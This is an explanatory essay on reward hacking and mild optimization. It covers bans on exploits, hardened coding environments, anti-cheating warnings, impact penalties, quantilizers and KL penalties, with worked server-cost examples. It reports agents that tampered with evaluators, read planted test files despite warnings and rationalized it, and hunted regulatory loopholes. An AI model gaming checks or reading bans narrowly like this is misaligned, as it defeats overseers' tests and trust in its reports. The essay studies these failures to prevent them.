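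Under Theorem 1, the designer would have to forbid each bad plan separately, because the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. A designer who learned that one blackout is bad would still not know whether a blackout starting a minute later is bad. The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable.

If each outcome's safety is independent of the others', bans are a very inefficient way to convey preferences. When only one outcome in 1,000 is safe, learning that a particular outcome is unsafe provides about 0.0014 bits of information, because this was almost certain already, compared with about 10 bits for learning that it is safe.

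Theorem 2 allows some generalization by grouping outcomes so that those in the same group have the same value and different groups have independent values. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the highest attainability of a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, because a group is then no easier to reach than any one of its members.

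This step is doubtful for broad groups, because some version of "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" is probably attainable in almost every environment, even if each exact version is not. For such a group p is close to 1, and the bound falls to about 4 bits. The theorems are therefore strong evidence against specifying a safe goal case by case, but much weaker evidence against relying on a system that has learned broad concepts of harm. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work.

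The theorems also assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Someone who adds bans along the way can respond to what the agent tries, which takes much less information than anticipating everything it might try. This advantage disappears for failures that nobody notices, or that do irreversible damage the first time.

### A hundred rounds of bans

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested the cycle of bans in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took real rule systems with known loopholes, such as airline ticket contracts, and removed the amendments that had closed them. A language model proposed strategies in plain text, and a second model worked out each strategy's results and scored them. After each round of training, they added a ban on every successful exploit to the first model's prompt. Strategies that broke a ban received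 no reward. In five of the rule systems, this continued for 100 rounds.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Bans at the end | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

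The number of loopholes kept growing over the 100 rounds, but the best scores mostly came early, and by the end few or no strategies passed. The bans thus made exploits much less successful but did not end the search for them. Later strategies often used the same mechanism as earlier ones but sounded more compliant, because many bans described how an exploit earned points without forbidding its mechanism. This is some evidence that bans make exploits harder to recognize, though Liu and colleagues did not measure how often human inspectors would catch early and late strategies.

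Across all 32 historical rule systems, multiplying the points lost for bad outcomes by up to 20 delayed the first exploit but barely changed the share of known loopholes that the model found.

The model's exploits of drug patent law followed the order of the real reforms. It first used repeated 30-month delays to the approval of generic drugs, which Congress limited to one per application in 2003. It then used payments to competitors to stay off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. After that it used "product hopping", switching patients to a slightly changed drug, which Congress had not banned by 2026. Yudkowsky likewise cites companies that respond to a new law with the closest practice that is still legal. But the model may have read about these reforms in its original training, and Liu and colleagues note that such a match is only a tendency.

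The experiment also gave a bonus to any strategy that obeyed the bans and beat the best score so far. This rewarded the model for continuing to find better strategies, which ordinary training would not always do.

### Hardened coding environments

Developers of coding models face the same cycle when they remove shortcuts from training environments. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied finished solutions from a project's version history, from a built copy of the program and from a parallel source folder. The developers had to remove each source. In some environments, the same answer would still have been available elsewhere if they had only banned searching the history.

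*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, examined what remained after such a clean-up. The team had deleted later changes from the version histories and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. It then compared how often runs passed the tests when the model behaved in different suspicious ways.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
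| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the version history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Most of the familiar tricks were no longer positively correlated with success, but retrieving a solution by some remaining route was. One would expect this if hardening blocked the known routes and left similar ones open. But these are only correlations. Models may tamper when a task is too hard for them, and runs with tampering would then pass less often even if tampering sometimes helped.

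The Qwen team then added a monitor that reads the record of each run and penalizes behaviour on a list of suspicious patterns. During training, an AI reviewer looked for new tricks and added recurring ones to the list. This is close to the design that Christiano thought nobody would use. On three coding benchmarks, it had a large effect on average:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
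| Passed, no listed trick | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed using a listed trick | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model passed less often overall but did much better by the team's stricter measure. But the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement. A run with a trick that was not on the list counts as clean, so the 60.5% may include hidden failures. A detector not used in training could show how many. The team concludes that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve.

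A developer can also look for exploits before training starts. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi used a "hack agent" to attack the environments, fixed the weaknesses it found, and repeated this until the agent could find no successful exploit in any environment. Several rounds of finding and fixing exploits therefore happen before training, when the exploits do no harm. But this protects only against exploits that the hack agent can find, and the model may become better at finding exploits as it trains.

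There is good evidence that hardening the environment helps when selection pressure is fixed. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The most effective single measure was a stronger boundary around the evaluation, followed by reduced access to files. Unlike a ban on one exploit, both measures block many exploits at once, including some that nobody has thought of. The benchmark tests finished models, so it doesn't show whether training against the hardened environments would eventually produce new exploits.

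### Do warnings prevent unanticipated exploits?

A language model can also follow an instruction such as "don't cheat", which names no particular trick. If the model interprets the instruction as people mean it, it could avoid exploits its developers haven't foreseen.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested this on 89 realistic programming tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder called "admin", where the agent could find them, and automatically recorded any access. Five agents did the tasks under five sets of instructions, from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent accessed the planted files.

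| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking" | "Avoid information leaks" | "Avoid solution and test files" | "Don't read admin/" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

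(The column headings shorten the actual instructions.)

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic, since a developer can't name an unknown exploit. It reduced cheating by 43% to 54% in four of the models, so those models applied a broad idea of cheating to a case the warning didn't describe. But they still used the planted files in 12% to 25% of runs. Gemini cheated about a quarter more often with the warning than without it. In one run, its reasoning addressed whether using the planted solution was an exploit and concluded that it was legitimate problem-solving.

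Explicitly forbidding use of the planted files nearly stopped it in most models, but the exact wording mattered. In one run, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts despite being told not to read the folder, then reasoned that the instruction forbade reading the files but not running them. Gemini used the planted files in 14 of 86 runs when told not to read the folder, but in only 6 of 86 when told to avoid solution and test files in general. These counts are small, but they suggest that describing the kind of information to avoid can work better than naming its location.

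The test recorded only access to the planted files, so an agent that obeyed the ban but cheated in another way would count as honest. The agents also didn't always hide the cheating that was recorded. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

### Approved actions

Yudkowsky concludes that AI systems should work within approved categories of plans, instead of choosing from every plan except the forbidden ones. The company could allow its agent to resize or stop machines on a given list and give it no access to storage. This would rule out deleting the backups, shortening their lifetime and any other method that requires access to storage, even one nobody had thought of.

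Developers already use parts of this approach. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, which gives each of an agent's tool calls only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls that are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it "read-only" or "destructive". The standard defines these labels as hints, so a company can't rely on them unless another mechanism enforces them.

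An action's category can also be a poor guide to its effects. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies situations where reading something, which seems harmless, permanently removes an option that the agent needs. For instance, opening a one-time link uses it up. Liu and colleagues point out that approved actions can also do harm in combination. The agent also still optimizes within the approved list. If the list allows shutting down idle machines, the agent may shut down one that looks idle because it runs only once a month, to pay the staff.

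Allowing only approved actions also limits what an AI can do. People want advanced AI partly because it might find solutions they would not think of, such as a cure for a disease, and a list of familiar actions may exclude those solutions. Approving broader categories of action allows more discoveries but also more ways to do damage.

### Penalties on change in general

Another alternative is to penalize large changes whether or not anyone has listed them as bad. This is a way to approximate Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy, holding the omitted attributes constant. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe two such penalties. *Relative reachability* penalizes an action for reducing the agent's ability to reach desirable states, which encourages reversible actions. *Attainable utility preservation* penalizes an action for changing how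 well the agent could achieve a set of other goals, compared with a baseline action such as doing nothing:

score = R − λ · (sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(baseline)|) / scale.

R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the agent could still achieve the i-th other goal, and λ is the strength of the penalty. One choice for the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ under the baseline. The hope is that an action that affects many other goals will probably also affect what people care about, so the designer doesn't have to specify exactly what that is.

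Here is the formula applied to the server example, with made-up values of Q:

| | Do nothing | Stop idle machines | Also delete the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore yesterday's data | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Handle twice the traffic | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Produce last year's accounts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Change divided by scale | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Monthly saving | $0 | $9,000 | $12,000 |

If R is the saving in thousands of dollars, the agent deletes the backups when λ is below 9 and does nothing when λ is above 135. Between these values it only stops the idle machines. But if the designer leaves out the first goal, the two active plans receive the same penalty, and no value of λ makes the agent prefer the harmless one. The penalty can work without a ban on deleting backups, but only if some goal depends on them.

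The penalty applies to improvements as well as losses. This helps avoid giving the agent a reason to preserve or manipulate particular abilities, but it also discourages useful changes, such as adding a second backup site.

Overman and Bayati name three limitations of the original method. The designer has to calculate the best achievable result for every other goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that such measures work only in relatively simple settings, such as grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares. They require someone to observe the state of the environment, which is impossible when the agent works on the open internet.

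To make the idea practical, Overman and Bayati replace the calculated goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. They also adjust λ as the agent works. With a target violation rate of 5%, each observed violation raises λ by 0.95 times a step size, and each apparently safe action lowers it by 0.05 times the same step. In the long run, this keeps the violation rate at or below the target. The method requires a baseline action that is always safe, which may not exist for an agent already in charge of a power grid. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls only an average rate.

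Unnoticed violations would also undermine the guarantee, because each one counts as a safe action and makes the agent slightly less cautious. If people notice only half of the violations, a 5% target allows a true violation rate of 10%.

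## Does picking a good plan instead of the best one help?

Penalties and bans lower the scores of bad plans, but the agent still carries out whichever plan scores highest. Another approach is to change how the agent chooses. If a company needs its monthly server bill to fall by $8,000, the agent could stop searching once it finds a plan that does this. It would then have no reason to look for the extra $3,000 it could save by deleting the backups.

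### Any plan above a bar

The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. A satisficer sets an aspiration level and accepts any option that reaches it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) points out that a satisficer targets a whole range of outcomes and acts differently once it reaches that range, so satisficing is more than a way to optimize with less effort.

A pass/fail check already works like this if the agent draws at random from the passing plans, for instance by sampling plans one at a time and stopping at the first that passes. An agent that collects the passing plans and takes the one with the lowest bill is still a maximizer.

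Even when the agent picks at random from the plans that reach the bar, the outcome depends a lot on how high the bar is. The table shows this for the earlier example, where legitimate changes save up to $9,000 a month and 1% of plans save another $3,000 by deleting the backups.

| Required saving | Plans that pass | Accepted plans that delete the backups |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 67% | 1.5% |
| $6,000 | 34% | 2.0% |
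| $8,000 | 11% | 3.9% |
| $8,900 | 1.4% | 24% |
| Over $9,000 | at most 0.3% | 100% |

In the same example, the best of 1,000 plans deleted the backups about 96% of the time. Satisficing therefore helps a lot if ordinary good work can clear the bar, but it doesn't help if only a damaging plan can. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* found that a satisficer's exploration does not settle when its aspiration level is too high. An agent whose manager demands $10,000 might likewise keep trying plans until it found one that deletes the backups.

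If a fraction f of the base distribution passes, drawing at random from the passing plans makes each of them 1/f times as likely as before. This factor depends on how hard the task is, so the developer doesn't choose it.

### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that sets what fraction of plans qualify instead of what score they must reach. Her *quantilizer* ranks the plans in a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of her work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to take it, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between a human and a maximizer. At q = 100%, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it picks the best plan in that distribution.

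Suppose human administrators would choose among five plans with the frequencies in the third column.

| Plan | Monthly saving | Base distribution | q = 10% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $0 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Resize some machines | $4,000 | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Stop half of the idle machines | $6,000 | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Stop all idle machines | $9,000 | 4.9% | 49% | 90% |
| Stop them and delete the backups | $12,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

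The two best plans together make up 5% of the base distribution, so at q = 10% they account for half of the choices. A maximizer would delete the backups every time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out a short proof of the property that makes quantilizers interesting. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Plans above the cutoff have a total base probability of at most q, and the quantilizer scales each of them up to D(a)/q. Plans below the cutoff get zero. A plan that lies across the cutoff, like stopping half of the idle machines at q = 10%, gets only what is left over. So for every plan,

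Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

The proof holds even if the harm is invisible to the success check, every inspector and the agent itself, and even if all the harmful plans are at the top of the ranking. This answers the claim that the side effects hardest to detect become the most likely. A hidden side effect can still become more common under a quantilizer, as the deleted backups do in the table, but by a factor of at most 1/q. The developer only has to know that plans drawn from the base distribution rarely do harm, and doesn't have to list the possible harms, as with bans, or choose goals that would reveal them, as with penalties on change.

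Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit achieves a higher expected score. Suppose no plan may become more than 100 times as likely as it was. The highest expected score then comes from giving the best plan 100 times its base probability, then doing the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 100%, which is what a quantilizer with q = 1% does.

A language model can approximate this rule by writing 1,000 plans, ranking them and picking one of the top ten at random. A plan with base probability D appears 1,000 × D times in the sample on average, and the model picks each copy with probability at most one in ten, so the chance of carrying out that plan is at most 100 × D. Best-of-100 sampling has the same limit, because the chance that a plan appears among its 100 samples is at most 100 × D, but its picks score lower on average. With normally distributed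 scores, they average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for the top 1%.

### How much protection is that?

Suppose a harmful plan has a base probability of one in a million and outscores every clean plan, and scores are otherwise normally distributed.

| q | Average score, in standard deviations | Highest chance of the harmful plan per choice | Over 10,000 independent choices |
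|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |

Picking the best of a million plans would give an average score of about 4.9 standard deviations, with a 63% chance of picking the harmful plan in a single choice. At q = 1%, the quantilizer gives up a little under half of that score and cuts the risk per choice by a factor of more than 6,000. This is a very good trade for an agent that makes a few important decisions, but a much worse one for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, because the risk accumulates. A company that could accept only a 1% risk over 10,000 choices would have to set q to 100%, which means no optimization.

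The bound also gives no protection against common harms. If plans with a hidden side effect make up 1% of the base distribution, as in the earlier example with inspectors, a quantilizer with q = 1% could choose such a plan every time.

A quantilizer's guarantee holds only if the quantilizer is allowed to fail. In the earlier hard task, about 83% of the passing plans switch off a security control. Only 0.6% of all plans pass, so most of the top tenth from which a quantilizer with q = 10% chooses are plans that fail. It chooses a passing plan with the control off 5% of the time, a passing plan with the control on 1% of the time, and a failing plan the other 94%. If the company reruns it until a plan passes, the share of accepted plans with the control off goes back up to about 83%. In general, if the company accepts a fraction r of the quantilizer's choices and redraws the rest, the limit on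 amplification rises from 1/q to 1/(qr).

### When does a quantilizer have the best guarantee?

Carey compared quantilizing with its two extremes, maximizing the score and imitating the demonstrations. In his model, the true value of an action is its score plus an unmeasured part, which can be positive or negative. He assumes that the unmeasured part lowers the value of the demonstrations by at most k on average. The idea is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must still get it roughly right when demonstrating the task. The best strategy is the one with the highest guaranteed value for any unmeasured part within this limit.

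| Limits on the unmeasured part | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It can be very bad, but only moderately good | Quantilizing |
| It can be very good, but only moderately bad | Maximizing or imitating |
| It can be very good or very bad | Imitating |

If the unmeasured part can only do harm, a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose deleting the backups costs the company an average of $50,000 a month in lost data. Human administrators delete them once in 1,000 times, so k, the average harm when they choose the plan, is $50 a month.

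| q | Average saving | Average hidden loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3,053 | $50 | $3,003 |
| 10% | $7,530 | $500 | $7,030 |
| 5% | $9,060 | $1,000 | $8,060 |
| 1% | $9,300 | $5,000 | $4,300 |
| 0.1% | $12,000 | $50,000 | −$38,000 |

A moderate q works best here because the good plans are much more common than the harmful one. Reducing q from 5% to 1% adds only $240 to the average saving but $4,000 to the hidden loss. But the company needs at least a rough idea of k to choose q well.

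The guarantee weakens if ordinary plans have large *benefits* that the score leaves out. For example, some administrators might test the backups by restoring one. This costs money, so their plans rank low and a quantilizer with a small q never picks them. It loses the benefit of the test without choosing an unusual plan. In the second row of the comparison, the worst case is that all the unmeasured benefits belong to plans below the cutoff, while every plan above it does as much harm as the limits allow. A maximizer can lose no more than that and gets a higher score, so its guarantee is better. In the third row, harm has no limit, so only exact imitation has a guarantee.

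Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with scores that a maximizer can game. In Mountain Car, a car should reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewards being far to the right, so the maximizer parks on the right-hand hill. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should keep moving forward, but the score rewards leaning forward, so the maximizer falls over. In Video Pinball, the designer wants a high score without the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations, out of 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

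The quantilizers did better than the maximizer on all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 1% also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with a larger q hardly improved on it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only Video Pinball met the condition for the guarantee, because the bumper trick can only reduce the true value, but quantilizing did not work best there. Carey notes that the networks saw only a sample of the base distribution and only approximated its top fraction. At q = 1%, the network had about 38 demonstrations to copy in Hopper but only four in Video Pinball, which may explain part of the difference.

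### Where does a safe base distribution come from?

Demski and Garrabrant raise this question about any method that relies on "trusted" distributions, and consider it a serious gap. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate for a trusted distribution because people have a track record. If administrators regularly deleted backups, companies would have found out when their databases failed.

For an AI agent, the convenient base distribution is the model's own distribution of plans. But if reinforcement learning has taught the model to take shortcuts, that distribution includes them, and the quantilizer can make them more frequent. A quantilizer with q = 10% built on a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs, could cheat in up to 8%. If the model cheats in half of its runs, the quantilizer gives no protection at any q below one half.

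A model that imitates people avoids this problem only if it also imitates how rarely they do unusual things. An imitator that produces a strange, harmful plan once in 100,000 attempts would look nearly perfect in tests, but at q = 1%, such plans could make up one in 1,000 choices. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would have to examine about three million plans and find no harmful ones. Somebody would also have to recognize any harm in those plans. The bound holds even for undetectable harms, but evidence that the base distribution is safe still depends on detecting them.

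A safe base distribution also limits what the system can achieve. A quantilizer never picks a plan with a base probability of zero, and it rarely picks one that humans would almost never think of. With q = 1%, its work is about as good as the top 1% of human attempts, which would be enough to run servers well. But if a cure for a disease required an idea that people have once in a trillion attempts, q would have to be so small that the bound allowed almost anything. *New paper* also describes quantilizers as weak in cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

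### Long sequences of choices

An agent that works for weeks makes many choices that build on each other. If it quantilizes each step separately with q = 10%, each step can make a harmful choice ten times as likely as in the base distribution, so a harmful sequence of six steps can become a million times as likely. If it instead quantilizes over whole policies, meaning rules for what to do in every situation, the increase is at most tenfold, but a different problem arises.

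*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents in worlds where a few situations show a false, high reward. If an agent can reach a single faulty sensor by thousands of routes, the highest-scoring policies may all lead to it, and a random choice among them only determines the route. The risk depends on the total probability of all the harmful plans, however unlikely each one is. For example, if there are 1,000 ways to lose a company's data, each with a base probability of one in 100,000, together they make up 1% of the base distribution, and a quantilizer with q = 1% has no useful bound on the chance of choosing one of them.

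Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose among *situations* with a high observed reward. In the simplest version, the agent explores every situation, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If 0.1% of situations have a false reward and enough situations offer a high reward, this agent loses at most about 6% of the best possible reward, while a maximizer can lose nearly all of it. For worlds where an agent can't stay in one place, they define a version that chooses among policies whose rewards come from non-overlapping sets of situations. They call this version impractical because it would have to evaluate every policy.

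The test of the simple version used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four others had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Good tiles | Maximizer (Q-learning) | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
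| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The maximizer spent almost all its time on the false tile. The quantilizer did better as the number of good tiles grew, but its results varied widely between runs because an agent that happens to choose the false tile stays there. With one good tile and δ = 0.8, the trained agent fell far short of the ideal rule, which would average about 0.45 by choosing evenly between the two high-reward tiles.

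The method works best where honest success is common and scores nearly as well as cheating. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which an agent earned about 20% more points by going in circles than by winning. A quantilizer could give up those extra points and choose from many winning strategies.

### Can a milder agent still seek power?

A satisficer has no rule against maximizing. As MIRI pointed out, it could build a maximizer and delegate the task to it, because that is a very effective way to meet a threshold. A quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. But programmers often run a program that searches for the cheapest configuration. A quantilizer that imitates them might do the same, and the search program would then apply selection pressure that q doesn't limit.

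*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more general reason for caution. It uses "power" to mean the ability to reach many different outcomes. In a simplified example from the video game Pac-Man, Pac-Man can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and a maximizer stays alive in four of them, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

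A satisficer shows the same tendency. Suppose it accepts any outcome worth at least 3 and picks at random among those. In the two of the six orders where death is worth 0, it always survives. In the other four, it picks death half the time, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this kind of tendency holds for any *retargetable* decision rule, which roughly means that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. They list maximizers, satisficers and some quantilizers as examples.

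The quantilizers on that list have a uniform base distribution, meaning that every option is equally likely before selection. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines them in the same way. This removes the protection that Taylor intended. If most possible outcomes require the agent to gain resources or avoid being switched off, a uniform base distribution already favours those outcomes. A base distribution of human behaviour doesn't, because people seldom take over a computer network to finish a task. A quantilizer could make such takeovers at most 1/q times as common. The two results are compatible because they assume different base distributions.

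Turner and Tadepalli count possible goals, so their results don't show which goals training will produce. They say the results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world, and aren't worrying if the AI shares human interests or isn't retargetable. But they expect better training methods to make agents more retargetable, since a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks.

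### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent without this preference. The agent is given a set of acceptable results, which can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. For example, a user might ask it to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most €1 each. The agent uses a model of its environment to work out which average results it can still achieve from each situation. At every step, it chooses an action and a new target so that the overall average stays within the set. Dima and colleagues prove that this works if the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and if the request was achievable at the start.

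An upper limit can substantially reduce side effects. In the example with savings of up to $9,000, a plan drawn at random from those that save *at least* $8,000 deletes the backups 3.9% of the time. If the plan must save *between* $8,000 and $9,000, this falls to 1%, the same as in the base distribution. The harmful plans lose their advantage because most of it came from savings above $9,000. This exact result depends on all amounts of legitimate savings being equally likely. If large legitimate savings were rare, plans that delete the backups would still have an advantage within the range.

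Many actions will usually satisfy the request, and the agent can use this freedom to act more safely. Dima and colleagues suggest staying close to a default policy, such as one learned from people, and avoiding situations with a high "disordering potential", a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or wanted to cause disorder. They advise against fully minimizing such measures, since that would also be optimization, and propose choosing at random, with safer actions more likely to be chosen. An agent following this advice would be reluctant to acquire administrator rights it didn't need. It might still delete the backups, because deleting them would give it few new ways to cause disorder.

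The guarantee also covers only averages. An agent could meet a $6,000 target on average by deleting the backups half the time, which saves $12,000, and saving nothing the other half. Dima and colleagues recommend preferring actions that keep the variation small, which would discourage this. Their algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, and its computation grows with the number of possible transitions, so it is far from ready for an agent on a company's real servers. They report preliminary signs that agents with a single measure can learn the information they need by reinforcement learning.

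### Tests on language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a similar rule to the choice among a language model's answers. It sets minimum levels for secondary goals such as harmlessness and maximizes a primary goal such as helpfulness. As motivation, the paper reports that on a harmlessness score that ran from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so pushing the score much higher may bring little benefit. But the method sets minimums only for measured qualities. It still maximizes helpfulness, possibly at the expense of qualities that have no minimum, and of harmlessness where the score is wrong.

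Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested how a filter and a maximizer interact. For each of 714 prompts that ask for harmful content, they sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removed those that a safety filter rejected, and chose among the rest. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen answer was unsafe. When they chose the answer that the Beaver reward model scored highest, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. In most of the unsafe choices at 256 samples, a safe answer was available but an unsafe one scored higher. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gave a larger unsafe share than choosing at random among the accepted answers, and the gap grew with the number of samples.

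Wachi and colleagues also tested a milder rule that limits how far selection can concentrate on a few answers. With the Beaver scores, it stayed closer to the baseline than best-of-n did. Their theory bounds how much selection under this rule can increase unsafe answers, however many samples the system draws. But the rule cannot remove unsafe answers that already passed the filter.

Their limit is looser than a quantilizer's because it applies to the distribution as a whole and not to each answer. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a concentration of at most 100 on their measure. Another rule with the same concentration could choose a one-in-a-million answer about 1% of the time, 100 times as often as the quantilizer could. (A rule that only matched the quantilizer's KL divergence, 4.6 nats, could choose it about 38% of the time.)

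The result reversed with a different reward model, Skywork, even though the answers and the filter were the same. The unsafe share under best-of-256 fell to 6.8%. The milder rule did worse, at 8.7%, because it made less use of a grader that ranked safe answers above unsafe ones. Selecting less strongly therefore helps protect against a bad grader, but with a good grader it lowers the quality of the chosen answers and sometimes their safety.

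In principle, a developer could adjust the strength of selection to suit the grader. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the strength at which true quality peaks, and reports that this reduces reward hacking with little computation. But if the measure of true quality used for tuning also misses the side effect, the system may select too hard, whereas a quantilizer's bound would still hold.

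## Does limiting training or search help?

A quantilizer weakens selection when a system chooses a plan. Developers more often weaken it during training, by penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point or by stopping early. Both methods rely on harm being rarer near the starting point than far from it, since neither identifies which plans are harmful.

### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the base model. Developers want it close because they expect the grader's scores to be most reliable on outputs like the base model's, which are the kind the grader learned from. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target.

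The ideal solution weights each plan by exp(score/β), so a side effect that adds g to a plan's score multiplies its odds by exp(g/β). In the server example, legitimate changes save up to $9,000 a month, and 1% of plans save another $3,000 by deleting the backups. Suppose scores are measured in thousands of dollars and each deletion costs the company an average of $50,000 a month in lost data.

| β | Average saving on the bill | Plans that delete the backups | Average saving after the hidden loss |
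|---|---|---|---|
| (No training) | $4,530 | 1% | $4,030 |
| 9 | $5,280 | 1.4% | $4,580 |
| 3 | $6,550 | 2.7% | $5,220 |
| 1 | $8,510 | 17% | $70 |
| 0.5 | $10,910 | 80% | −$29,240 |

The company is better off with β = 3 than without training, but with β = 1 it has lost nearly all of the benefit. However, the company sees only the bill, which keeps getting lower as β decreases.

### Rare, enormous scores

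Deleting the backups can add only $3,000 to a plan's score. Kwa and colleagues studied what a KL penalty achieves when errors in the score have no such limit. They proved (Theorem 1) that if the base model's scores have a heavy tail, another distribution of outputs can have an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base as small as you like. Theorem 3 extends this to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

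The proof takes all outputs that score above some high level t and makes them more common, until they are a share c/t of the total. Each scores more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln((c/t) / P(score > t)).

As t rises, the share c/t shrinks, while the logarithm grows because scores that high become rarer. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product of the share and the logarithm falls to zero. The table gives the KL divergence in nats for c = 10, for the same power law, exponential and normal distributions as before.

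| t | Share of outputs above t | Power law | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

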